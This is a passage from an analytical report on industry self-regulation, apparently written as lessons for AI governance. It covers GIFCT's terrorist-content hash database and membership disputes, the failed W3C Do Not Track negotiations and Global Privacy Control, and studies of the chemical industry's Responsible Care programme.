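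The European code partly addresses this problem by setting criteria for the framework's content. In California, companies have more room to keep their promises separate from the commitments the law can punish them for breaking. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Stelling and colleagues judged the older, voluntary policy more comprehensive. Two months later, Anthropic loosened the voluntary policy's promise to pause.

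## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism and its disputes over members and dues

Social media companies faced many of the same problems in working together before AI developers did, and one of their joint bodies has lasted. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to keep terrorist material off their services. Unlike a pledge, GIFCT has staff, a budget and a tool members can use every day. One founder has since left, and there have been disputes over who may join and who should pay.

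### From four companies to a non-profit

The founders built on earlier work. GIFCT's *About* page mentions the EU Internet Forum, a European initiative on extremist content, and an existing industry database of digital fingerprints. In *Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, and YouTube launch anti-terrorism partnership*, Ricker and Robertson wrote that the companies aimed to remove recruitment material and promote messages that might dissuade potential recruits. According to Israel Hayom (2024), the companies acted under pressure from the American and European governments.

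On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live. According to GIFCT's annual report for 2024 (GIFCT, 2025), the attack convinced the founders that the industry had to pool more of its abilities. They turned GIFCT into an independent non-profit, which began operating in 2020.

Christchurch also led to an emergency procedure. When an attacker films a killing, GIFCT's board decides whether to activate a formal response. If it does, staff alert member companies and the relevant governments, and members can add fingerprints of the footage to the shared database. Other kinds of alert cover attacks without such footage. GIFCT activated the procedure 35 times between 2019 and the end of 2025, including 14 times in 2025.

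### How the shared database works

The fingerprints are hashes, numbers that software calculates from a file. Nobody can rebuild a picture or video from its hash, so companies can exchange hashes without sharing the material or any data about the person who posted it.

Suppose a moderator at company A finds a video that celebrates a terrorist attack. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes what happens next:

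1. Company A calculates the video's hash.
2. If the video meets GIFCT's published criteria, A adds the hash to the database with a label, such as "glorification of terrorist acts". GIFCT's staff can also create hashes.
3. A user later uploads a copy to company B, whose software calculates the copy's hash and looks for it in the database.
4. When B's software finds a match, it flags the post for a person to review.
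5. Company B decides under its own rules whether to remove the post.

Other companies therefore don't have to follow Company A's decision. If the copy on Company B's platform is part of a news report, B can leave it up. But B also decides how to use the database, and GIFCT's description doesn't mention anything that would stop a company from skipping the human review and removing every match.

Correcting a mistake also depends on the members. A company that disagrees with a hash can leave feedback, and the company that added the hash may then remove it. By the end of 2025, only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it in agreement. That could mean the hashes are accurate, or that few people check them. Checking also gets harder over time, because companies eventually delete the original files under their own retention policies and privacy law.

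At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents. There are about six hashes per item, presumably because people edit and re-upload the same material, and an altered copy can produce a different hash. A single killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for almost 120,000 of the hashes.

Not all members use the database. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but only 23 names were on its list of members that had connected to the database or were in the process of connecting. Facebook, Instagram and their parent company, Meta, each count as one of the 23. TikTok, Snap and Anthropic, which all joined GIFCT in 2025, are not on the list.

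### Founders' seats and founders' money

GIFCT's board at first consisted only of the four founders (GIFCT, 2022). The board provides the operating budget and has a say in which companies may join. In summer 2024 it changed the bylaws to allow up to two more directors, whom the members elect every year. GIFCT (2025) announced in December that Discord and Twitch had won the first two of these seats, for 2026.

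According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still have board seats by right. If each director has one vote, the three founders can together outvote the two elected members.

An advisory committee of 18 experts and officials represents people outside the industry. Governments and international organisations must be in the minority, and the chair can't be a government representative. Only governments that belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promise to protect rights on the internet, may take part. The committee advises the board but has no vote on it. The board reviews the committee's membership, so the companies influence who advises them.

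The founders provided GIFCT's money until the end of 2021, when it started suggesting voluntary contributions to other members based on their revenue. The two most recent annual reports give these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members at year end | 33 | 39 |
| Contributions | $3.21 million, from members | $3.76 million, from members and outside donors |
| Total spending | $3.31 million | $3.24 million |
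| Spending on incident response and the database | $184,000 | $216,000 |

The voluntary system put most of the cost on a few companies. Its top tier in 2024 started at $750,000, and at most four companies can have paid that much, because five such payments would have exceeded total contributions. If three did, they provided at least 70% of the money, and the other 30 members gave less than $32,000 each on average.

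This is a mild form of free-riding. A small video site can use a database that the largest companies pay for, but its membership also helps those companies by closing off one more place where the same video could spread. The founders may therefore have been willing to subsidise small members, but they had less obvious reason to subsidise another large company.

In 2025 GIFCT made dues compulsory, which it said would be more sustainable and equitable. The annual report doesn't give the rates. Contributions rose by 17% that year, but the 2025 figure includes outside donors, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from dues.

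### TikTok's long route to membership

In 2024 WIRED reported on disputes within GIFCT over TikTok's attempt to join, unequal contributions and the board position of X, as Twitter had been renamed under Elon Musk. Published documents confirm much of what happened to TikTok and X but contain little about the reasons.

By September 2022, TikTok had begun preparing to join GIFCT. *Announcing Tech Against Terrorism's Newest Member* (Southey, 2022) reported that month that TikTok had taken part in the mentorship programme of Tech Against Terrorism, a group that also helped applicants meet GIFCT's entry criteria. Applicants must publicly ban terrorist activity, let users report posts and appeal against decisions, publish regular transparency reports and commit to human rights. They must also show interest in new technical tools and support civil-society work against extremism.

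TikTok sent representatives to GIFCT's working groups in 2024 but was still not a member. It announced on 19 November 2025 that it had joined. Its statement, *Combatting extremism and radicalisation* (2025), presents membership as recognition of years of consistent effort. Neither this statement nor GIFCT's annual reports explain why joining took three years.

TikTok may not yet have met all the criteria, or the board may have been reluctant. The board certainly had a conflict of interest, because YouTube and Meta had seats on it and TikTok competes with YouTube and Meta's Instagram for viewers and advertisers. American politicians were also deeply suspicious of TikTok's Chinese ownership, which would have made any company wary of sharing sensitive information with it. These concerns could have motivated the directors, but the documents don't show that any director acted on them.

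Whatever the reason, the delay in admitting TikTok left a large gap in the forum's coverage. In the first half of 2025, TikTok removed more than 6.5 million videos under its rules against violent and hateful organisations. The forum exists to stop such material moving between platforms, so it has a strong interest in admitting a company that handles so much of it.

### How X left

X caused the opposite problem, because it was already on the board. In August 2024 The Sunday Times reported that members were unhappy about posts on X by Hamas, the Palestinian militant group. BusinessWorld's summary of the report, *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*, says members believed that X's membership and board seat undermined GIFCT's credibility. Israel Hayom attributes the same complaint to GIFCT itself, which would make it much more serious. BusinessWorld's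 version is safer to rely on because it adds that neither GIFCT nor X had immediately responded to requests for comment.

GIFCT's reports show that X left in two steps. The report for 2024, published in mid-2025, lists X among the companies connected to the database but names only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as board members. The next report says that X ended its membership in 2025 "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", and thanks it for its contributions. It doesn't mention Hamas, unpaid contributions or pressure from other members. Any of these may still have played a part, but there is no documentary evidence that GIFCT expelled X or that X left over money.

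X's *TERREG Report 2025*, written under European rules on terrorist content, still lists GIFCT among the organisations the company works with, though the passage may describe the time before X left.

The other members had no good way to resolve the dispute. If X stayed, critics could ask why a company with Hamas posts on its service helped to run a counter-terrorism body. When X left, it lost access to the database and its moderators stopped contributing hashes. Its departure may have made GIFCT more credible, but GIFCT now covers less of the internet.

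X's departure also shows how little power GIFCT has over its members. Its staff help companies keep meeting the entry criteria, but a company that no longer wants the help can resign, as Lenox observed of voluntary schemes generally.

### Secrecy and outside influence

Civil-society groups have criticised GIFCT for its secrecy and for the influence that outsiders, especially governments, may have over what companies remove.

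The complaint about secrecy follows from the database's design. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access to the list of hashes, and an outsider who saw it could not tell what was on it, because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. Suppose one company mistakes a clip that documents a war crime for propaganda and adds its hash to the database. If several other companies remove copies of the clip, the person who posted it can appeal to each of them, but may never learn that all the removals began with the same database entry.

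Concern about governments partly involves the criteria for including material in the database. At first the database covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. States decide who is on that list, and the database would not have covered a far-right gunman acting alone. In 2019 GIFCT added footage made by attackers, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. It now classifies most material by behaviour, which makes it less dependent on a government list but leaves more to a moderator's judgement. "Glorification", for example, accounts for about three-quarters of the behaviour-based labels and is harder to define than membership of a listed group.

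Government officials also take part in GIFCT's discussions. They made up 23% of working-group participants in 2024, when the FBI and Britain's Home Office were both represented. GIFCT's main safeguard is that each company decides for itself what to do about each post. This protects against a direct order, but it doesn't help much if companies are anxious to please the same governments.

GIFCT has responded to criticism with several reforms. It commissioned a human-rights assessment, published in 2021, and requires members to commit publicly to respecting human rights. In 2024 it asked researchers at START, an American terrorism research centre, to lead a review of the database with companies, officials and civil-society experts. The reviewers recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT promised to adopt during 2025.

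Progress has been slow. The 2021 assessment recommended a broader board, but the first elected directors didn't take their seats until 2026. About 2% of hashes had feedback at the end of 2024, and the share was about the same a year later. In the 2025 report, the advisory committee's chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote that its members were unanimous in wanting "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and its board, which suggests they were unhappy with the existing ones. His predecessor, Ghayda Hassan, had hoped that membership would expand beyond subsidiaries of companies already involved, but one of the seven members that joined in 2025 was GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, an existing member.

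Publishing an error rate would answer the critics more convincingly, without revealing anything useful to terrorists. An independent reviewer could check the original files behind a random sample of hashes, while the companies still have those files, and report how many should not be in the database.

### Why GIFCT survived

GIFCT is still active. Its *News & Updates* page records responses to attacks in Montreal in June 2026 and in Schongau, Germany, that July. GIFCT's membership grew from 33 to 39 in 2025 despite X's departure, and the contributions it received exceeded its spending by about $520,000.

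The database gives members a practical reason to stay. A company that finds a terrorist video has to review it anyway, so sharing the hash takes little extra work and helps every other member find copies. Because a company saves almost nothing by holding back, free-riding is much less tempting than in the earlier example of five firms. The database is also cheap to run. Together with incident response, it took up only about 7% of GIFCT's spending in 2025, so the founders could keep it going without X's money.

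Members can also share hashes without agreeing on what to remove. Companies with very different rules can use the same list, as AI developers can with the jailbreak warnings they exchange through the Frontier Model Forum. The disputes over TikTok and X concerned decisions that members had to make together, such as who may join and who sits on the board, and the database could keep working while they argued.

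Government pressure also gave the companies a reason to cooperate. It helped bring them together in 2017, and GIFCT still tells prospective members that joining will improve their standing with policymakers. But it was not enough to keep X in the group. Russell also described weakening international cooperation and the dismantling of some counter-terrorism institutions in 2025, the year a record seven companies joined. This suggests that government pressure is no longer the only reason companies belong to GIFCT, although European rules on terrorist content still give them a legal reason to care about the problem.

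GIFCT's annual report gives the number of hashes members have shared, but not how many matches those hashes produced or how many posts companies removed as a result. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the database reduces the spread of terrorist material or mainly records what companies have already found.

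## The Do Not Track working group, a negotiation that never reached a working standard

The browser makers and advertisers negotiating over Do Not Track had to agree on what it meant before it could be useful, whereas GIFCT's members could share a database while disagreeing about what to remove.

Do Not Track is a browser setting for asking companies not to follow a user from one website to another. Suppose someone reads about HIV on one site and unpaid taxes on another, and both pages carry advertisements from the same network. The browser fetches each advertisement directly from the network, which recognises the browser by a cookie, a small file with an identifying number. The network can then add both visits to one profile. When Do Not Track is on, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request. This line blocks neither the cookie nor the advertisement, so the user's privacy depends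 on whether the network chooses to honour it.

### Regulators ask for a standard

One early source of the idea was a 2007 paper in which ten consumer groups proposed a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the American list for refusing telemarketing calls. In December 2010, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called on the technology and advertising industries to give people a more uniform way to refuse targeted advertising. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, set up its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011. In W3C's launch announcement, *"Do Not Track" Standards for the Web*, Doty and Roessler wrote that American and European regulators wanted a standard quickly, and the group aimed to publish one by mid-2012.

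The Future of Privacy Forum's *W3C Work Group Releases "Do Not Track" Draft Documents* lists Google, Facebook, Yahoo, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla among the participants. The FTC, a German privacy regulator and campaigners such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation took part as invited experts. According to W3C's FAQ page, *Tracking Protection Working Group*, W3C expected anyone with a financial interest to join the consortium and pay dues, while public-interest participants could apply to take part for free. The group published its emails and minutes, so its disputes are much better documented than TikTok's long wait to join GIFCT.

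American advertising associations already had a joint programme, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which let people click an icon to opt out of targeted advertisements. At a White House event in February 2012, the Alliance said it expected to add browser signals to this programme within nine months. The following month, the FTC said that an effective Do Not Track system must also limit data collection.

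### What counts as tracking?

Advertisers tended to read "do not track" as "do not target", which would let the network in the example record the visits to the HIV and tax pages but not use them to choose advertisements. The FTC and consumer groups read it as "do not collect", which would stop the network from keeping the record at all, apart from agreed exceptions.

By July 2013 the group had two rival texts. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use* (2013) explains the chairs' choice between them and compares their definitions of tracking. The chairs' June draft covered any data that a company kept or used after delivering a page and could link to a particular user or device. The Alliance's proposal covered only the addresses of pages that someone had visited on unrelated sites. Under that proposal, a company that deleted the addresses could still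 score the interests of a user who had switched Do Not Track on, attach the scores to a cookie and use them to target advertisements.

Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, illustrated the problem in comments archived below the Digital Advertising Alliance's *Objections to Editors' Draft*. A company could delete every web address and still keep a file listing "HIV/AIDS", "Back Taxes" and "Gay Bars" as a visitor's interests, alongside his name and street address. The Alliance argued that the group should regulate how companies use data rather than whether they collect it, but its definition would have permitted this use too. Even the Online Publishers Association objected that people who turned on Do Not Track would not expect to keep seeing targeted advertisements.

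The advertising side had a stronger argument about competition. Both texts focused on third parties, such as advertising networks, and were more lenient toward the sites a person chose to visit. A large site with millions of regular visitors could therefore keep learning a great deal about them, while a small network that depended on data from many sites could not.

### Which uses to exempt

Both texts allowed "permitted uses" of data from people who had asked not to be tracked. Industry representatives said companies could need detailed browsing records for years to detect fraud, for about a year to prove that advertisements had run, and for up to seven years to satisfy accounting law. The chairs invited outside experts to test some of these claims. The president of the organisation that expected companies to keep records for a year said it had waived this requirement when companies asked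 for privacy reasons, but members still couldn't agree whether to rely on such waivers.

Industry members also said that one database would serve both marketing and the permitted uses, with access controls to keep the detailed records away from marketers. The browsing history would then exist for as long as the longest exemption allowed, so if accountants needed it for seven years, a one-year limit for everyone else wouldn't get it deleted any sooner. Several consumer advocates concluded that they couldn't support the approach.

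Mozilla, Stanford researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed a compromise in June 2012. It would have let advertisers target groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests, using cookies that did not identify individuals. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but insisted on keeping unique identifiers.

### Microsoft switches the signal on

At the end of May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the Do Not Track signal unless the user turned it off. In *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy*, Lynch explained that the company believed people should make a conscious choice to share information about their behaviour. He acknowledged that there was no agreement on how to respond to the signal and that Microsoft, which had its own advertising network, did not yet respond to it.

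The Alliance called the decision "unilateral"; Microsoft belonged to both the Alliance and the working group (ClickZ, *Microsoft Do Not Track Move Stuns Privacy Partners*). In June the working group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default. Microsoft kept to its plan, and that October the board of the Association of National Advertisers complained to Microsoft's chief executive (Prince, 2012, *Microsoft IE 10 Do Not Track Default Setting Assailed by Advertisers*).

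The advertisers were right that a browser's default setting doesn't show what a user wants, but this is also true when the default leaves the signal off. Since many people never change their settings, the default largely determines how much advertisers lose.

The Alliance's own figures suggest how large that loss could be. It said that targeted advertisements earned publishers twice as much as generic ones. If every advertisement were targeted and half the users opted out, publishers would lose a quarter of their advertising revenue:

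| Share of users opting out | Source of the figure | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Use of the Alliance's own opt-out in April 2013, according to a privacy advocate | Under 0.5% |
| 20–25% | Do Not Track signals in July 2013, according to an advertising association | 10–12.5% |
| 50% | The same association's short-term forecast | 25% |
| 80% | A high forecast reported by Yahoo | 40% |

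These loss estimates are probably too high, because not every advertisement was targeted. The advertising side supplied the shares for Do Not Track, and Mozilla's Alex Fowler asked for a published study to support them. Still, honouring an opt-out sent by half of all browsers cost much more than honouring one that hardly anyone used.

Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau told the working group in July 2013 that his members had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out from targeted advertising, but this was "no longer tenable". Microsoft was part of the reason, but antivirus programs, browser add-ons and even Wi-Fi routers could also send the signal, and advertisers had no reliable way to tell whether a person had chosen it. The Alliance's narrow definition of tracking was a response to this problem, since it would have let companies claim to honour a very common signal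 at little cost.

### New chairs and a disputed decision

In November 2012 Peter Swire, a law professor, replaced Aleecia McDonald as co-chair, joining Matthias Schunter of Intel. Swire met dozens of interested parties and tried to build an agreement around proposals from both sides. By then the group had missed several deadlines for a near-final draft, originally due in January 2012. In June 2013 Mayer counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails.

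On 15 July 2013 the chairs chose the June draft as the basis for further work. They rejected the Alliance's text mainly because it wouldn't change existing practice enough. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla had supported the June draft over the Alliance's proposal, while advertising associations predicted that few companies would adopt it.

Mayer resigned two weeks later. In his letter, which Chester (2013) quoted in a reply, he complained that at least 23 contested issues remained open and that the chairs had ignored their own deadline. "This is not process: this is the absence of process", he wrote. He had also objected to the choice of texts because neither came from the privacy advocates. Fielding, who worked for Adobe, complained instead that the chairs had considered objections to the Alliance's text but apparently not those to the June draft. Another member disagreed with Mayer in *Re: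 Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (2013) and called the July decision the most fundamental step towards a resolution in two years.

Swire left in August to join a White House review of intelligence. The Alliance withdrew on 17 September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote that the working group still hadn't defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent, and that W3C's procedures suited technical questions better than public policy. He also accused Swire of rejecting the industry's proposals "out of hand".

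Swire (2013) replied the same day that the group had spent more time on the Alliance's text than on any other proposed change, and that the chairs had explained their decision in about 40 pages. The archive supports him on that point. But Mastria was right that the group had not settled its most basic definitions, and people on the privacy side also complained about procedure. Swire no longer saw a workable path to a standard that both sides would actively support.

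The group did not immediately break up. According to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*, some associations on the Alliance's board planned to stay. But in a poll of members, 20 respondents thought the work was not in their interests, and a majority, 26, opposed continuing under the leaders' latest plan, according to a MediaPost article on Consumer Watchdog's site. W3C carried on, with Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Carl Cargill of Adobe joining Schunter as co-chairs.

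### A decision that bound no one

W3C's consensus rule doesn't require unanimity. Under the *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter*, if members still disagree after a proper discussion, the chair should record a decision and any objections and move on. The chairs did this in July 2013, so the Alliance had no formal veto.

Advertising companies would have had to do most of the work of honouring the Do Not Track signal, and W3C could not force them to do it. Any large group of them could therefore delay an agreement by withholding support, or make it worthless by leaving. This gave the chairs good reason to keep looking for a compromise, even after years of discussion had failed to produce one.

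The delay was probably harder on the privacy advocates than on the companies. While the talks continued, companies could keep collecting data and point to the talks when regulators asked about progress. The charter called for about a day's work a week from each participant, which is easier for a large company than for an academic or a small charity. But the Alliance also complained about the time and money it had spent and asked W3C to end the process, so stalling was probably not its only aim.

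Compliance would have been voluntary even if the group had agreed unanimously on a text. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), the group's final version of the compliance rules, describes practices to which a company "may claim adherence". A company that falsely claimed adherence might face legal trouble in some countries, but it could avoid that risk by making no claim.

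The most promising way to enforce the standard had come from the Alliance. Under a draft framework in the spring of 2013, ignoring the signal would have broken the Alliance's own code. The Alliance said that all its enforcement actions, including 19 by the Council of Better Business Bureaus, had ended successfully. Its code applied only to companies in its programme, but this was still more enforcement than W3C could offer. After the Alliance left, the working group could still write a standard, but it had lost the partner most able to make advertisers follow it.

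### Closed for lack of adoption

W3C extended the group's charter five times. The last charter, *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (W3C, 2016), took effect in January 2017 and focused on the Do Not Track signal itself. Jia (2019) announced on 17 January 2019 that the group had closed. W3C republished the specification as a note, which is not a standard, because "adoption has not proceeded".

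W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the final note on the signal, cites insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support. The members had considered a blunter draft, which Seltzer quoted in an email. It said that too few W3C members were willing to implement a standard that offered "enhanced privacy and transparency".

### Global Privacy Control: a similar signal with a law behind it

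In 2020 a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy researchers introduced Global Privacy Control. As with Do Not Track, the browser adds a short line to each request, but this signal lets users exercise a legal right. California's privacy law lets residents stop businesses from selling their personal data or sharing it for targeted advertising across sites, and the state's regulations require covered businesses to treat the signal as a valid request to do so. Other states, including Colorado and Connecticut, also require businesses to honour such signals.

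Honouring opt-out signals still costs companies money, but they can no longer escape the rule by leaving the negotiations. In August 2022 California's attorney general announced that the cosmetics retailer Sephora would pay $1.2 million to settle a case that included a claim that it had ignored opt-outs sent through Global Privacy Control.

Legislators also settled questions that had divided the working group, and not always in favour of the privacy advocates. People can use Global Privacy Control to opt out of having their data sold or shared, but it generally doesn't stop a business from collecting data about visitors to its own site. Large sites therefore keep the advantage that small advertising networks complained about. Colorado's law also matches the advertisers' position on defaults, because it requires an opt-out signal to reflect a person's own choice, not a default setting. From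 January 2027 California will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal, but users will still have to turn it on.

These laws protect only residents of the states that passed them, and many small businesses are exempt. Elsewhere in the United States, businesses may be as free to ignore the same signal as advertisers were to ignore Do Not Track.

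## Responsible Care and the effect of outside audits

Advertisers could abandon Do Not Track with few consequences. American chemical makers had more to lose by rejecting Responsible Care, their industry's safety and environmental programme, because their main trade association made it a condition of membership. The programme dates from the late 1980s, and more than 150 companies took part in 2023. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers have been able to test whether members behaved better than other companies, which would be hard to do for AI developers.

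### From Bhopal to a membership rule

The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, and another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, had a leak soon afterwards. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of the public with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

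Canadian chemical makers had a Responsible Care programme from the mid-1980s. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count versions in 45 countries by 2000. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in the United States. The council's *Responsible Care Overview* dates the launch to 1988, though members didn't ratify the programme until October 1989. The association had about 180 members, which made most of the country's chemicals.

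A company that disliked Responsible Care could still refuse it by leaving the association. Losing membership was a penalty, but probably a modest one. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes across American trade associations, points out that companies outside an association can still get many of the benefits of its lobbying.

### Codes without targets

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergencies and relations with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and how suppliers and customers handled products.

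Responsible Care's codes specified what a company had to do but not what results it had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for this reason. Antitrust law limited the penalties it could use, and its directors were chemical executives. The association relied mainly on embarrassment, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A chief executive whose company was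 behind might have to explain why to the others in a closed meeting.

The Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, tested the programme in 1992. Members had promised to make their safety and environmental policies public, so the campaigners telephoned 192 facilities with nine questions about them. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the required information. The reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, but not how much it polluted or whether it obeyed the law.

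### Who joined, and whether they improved

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, using government emissions data for 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

The researchers weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by how dangerous each one is, judging danger by the smallest accidental spill that a company must report. That reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that level.

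Companies were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were larger, had familiar names or concentrated on chemicals. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies were also more likely to join if they polluted heavily for their size and branch, or worked in one of the dirtier branches. This pattern fits adverse selection, though it is milder than in the earlier example, where every good performer stayed out. King and Lenox also found no sign that the problem was getting worse through clean companies leaving or dirty ones rushing to join.

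Members may have looked dirtier than they were, because companies in a safety programme might report their emissions more carefully. The researchers also measured a facility's size by its number of employees, so a plant that produced a lot with few workers would seem to pollute heavily for its size.

Joining Responsible Care didn't appear to help. Members reduced their pollution, relative to similar facilities, more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not sped up improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

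One possible reason is that membership protected companies from pressure. If every member can point to the same codes, outsiders find it harder to identify the worst polluters, and a company facing a lawsuit can argue that it followed accepted practice. Protected companies then have less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment. Economists call this moral hazard. It affects how companies behave after they join, whereas adverse selection affects which companies join.

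### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing members with non-members can misstate the programme's effect, because companies choose whether to join, and their reasons may also affect how much they pollute. This problem is called self-selection. Suppose members cut their emissions by 10% a year and non-members by 3%. If regulators were already forcing the companies that joined to clean up, those companies might have managed 12% a year without the programme, in which case joining slowed them down. If they joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted advice, they might have managed only 1% alone, in which case the programme helped more than the comparison suggests.

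In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among Responsible Care members between 1990 and 2000, but only 2.6% among non-members. This gap is easy to misread, because they found no average reduction they could credit to the program once they allowed for self-selection.

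They also found weaknesses in the earlier study. Its comparison of companies with themselves over time depended on the few that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox estimated the size of facilities in earlier years from the reported ratio of each year's production to the previous year's, which companies calculated inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

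To deal with self-selection, the economists looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. In their example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. Membership also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, where the New Jersey pressure gives the company no direct reason to change anything. The economists compared many plants like the one in Louisiana, whose owners had stronger or weaker reasons to join because of their other plants. This let them separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. The method doesn't work for companies with only one plant, so for the full sample they used other predictors, including whether a company belonged to the trade association before Responsible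 Care began.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version, covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that members' plants emitted on average 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have if their owners had stayed out. Members' pollution could still have fallen over those years. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference is equivalent to losing between three and four years of progress.

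The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't affect another. If Dow learned something in New Jersey that also helped in Louisiana, membership would look better than it was, so this error can't explain the bad result. But if Dow neglected Louisiana to do the work in New Jersey, the method would exaggerate the harm. The economists tested the assumption statistically, but such tests cannot prove it. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The draft, which used a smaller sample, found a 7–9% increase in pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis, while the published figure for pollution intensity is 15.1%. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not reduce its members' pollution before 2002 and may have increased it.

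### Does expulsion keep poor performers out?

Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade-association programmes in 2003, using data on more than 4,000 American chemical, textile, and pulp and paper companies. According to Lenox, heavier polluters were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had expelled members for breaking the rules.

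The threat of expulsion could deter companies that want the label without doing the work. But four programmes is a small sample, and Lenox describes the link to expulsion as speculation. High compliance could also make expulsion easier, rather than result from it. An association whose members mostly comply can expel the occasional offender without losing much income, whereas one full of poor performers would have to expel many of the companies that pay for it.

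### Outside auditors arrive

In 2002 the association approved a requirement for certification by outside auditors. One reason was that companies could by then meet most of the programme's requirements by obeying the law. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme.

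Research may have been another reason. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King says that the industry at first resisted his findings with Lenox but then responded constructively by changing the programme's leadership, designing a system to discipline and help companies that fell short, and bringing in outside checks. King has an interest in crediting his own research, but he cites a federal government report that also credited it.

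Certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete its first round by the end of 2007. An independent, accredited firm audits a company's headquarters and some of its facilities, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The company can use the association's own standard or combine the audit with one for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

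An auditor checks that the company has a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. The company must also show progress, but the standard sets no limit on emissions. A company with modest goals and good paperwork could therefore pass. The White House accord gives AI auditors a similar job.

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna compared changes in emissions at members' plants before and after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. A preliminary version in 2013 had reported a reduction, so the result appears to be sensitive to the data or method. Even in that version, members' emissions didn't begin to decline faster after certification.

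This finding is evidence against relying on auditors to fix a weak scheme, but it has limits. An average can hide improvements at some plants, and the study measured only what certification added to Responsible Care, not the programme's overall effect. The data end in 2010, before the association approved new codes on product and process safety in 2012.

### Fewer accidents, at least at first

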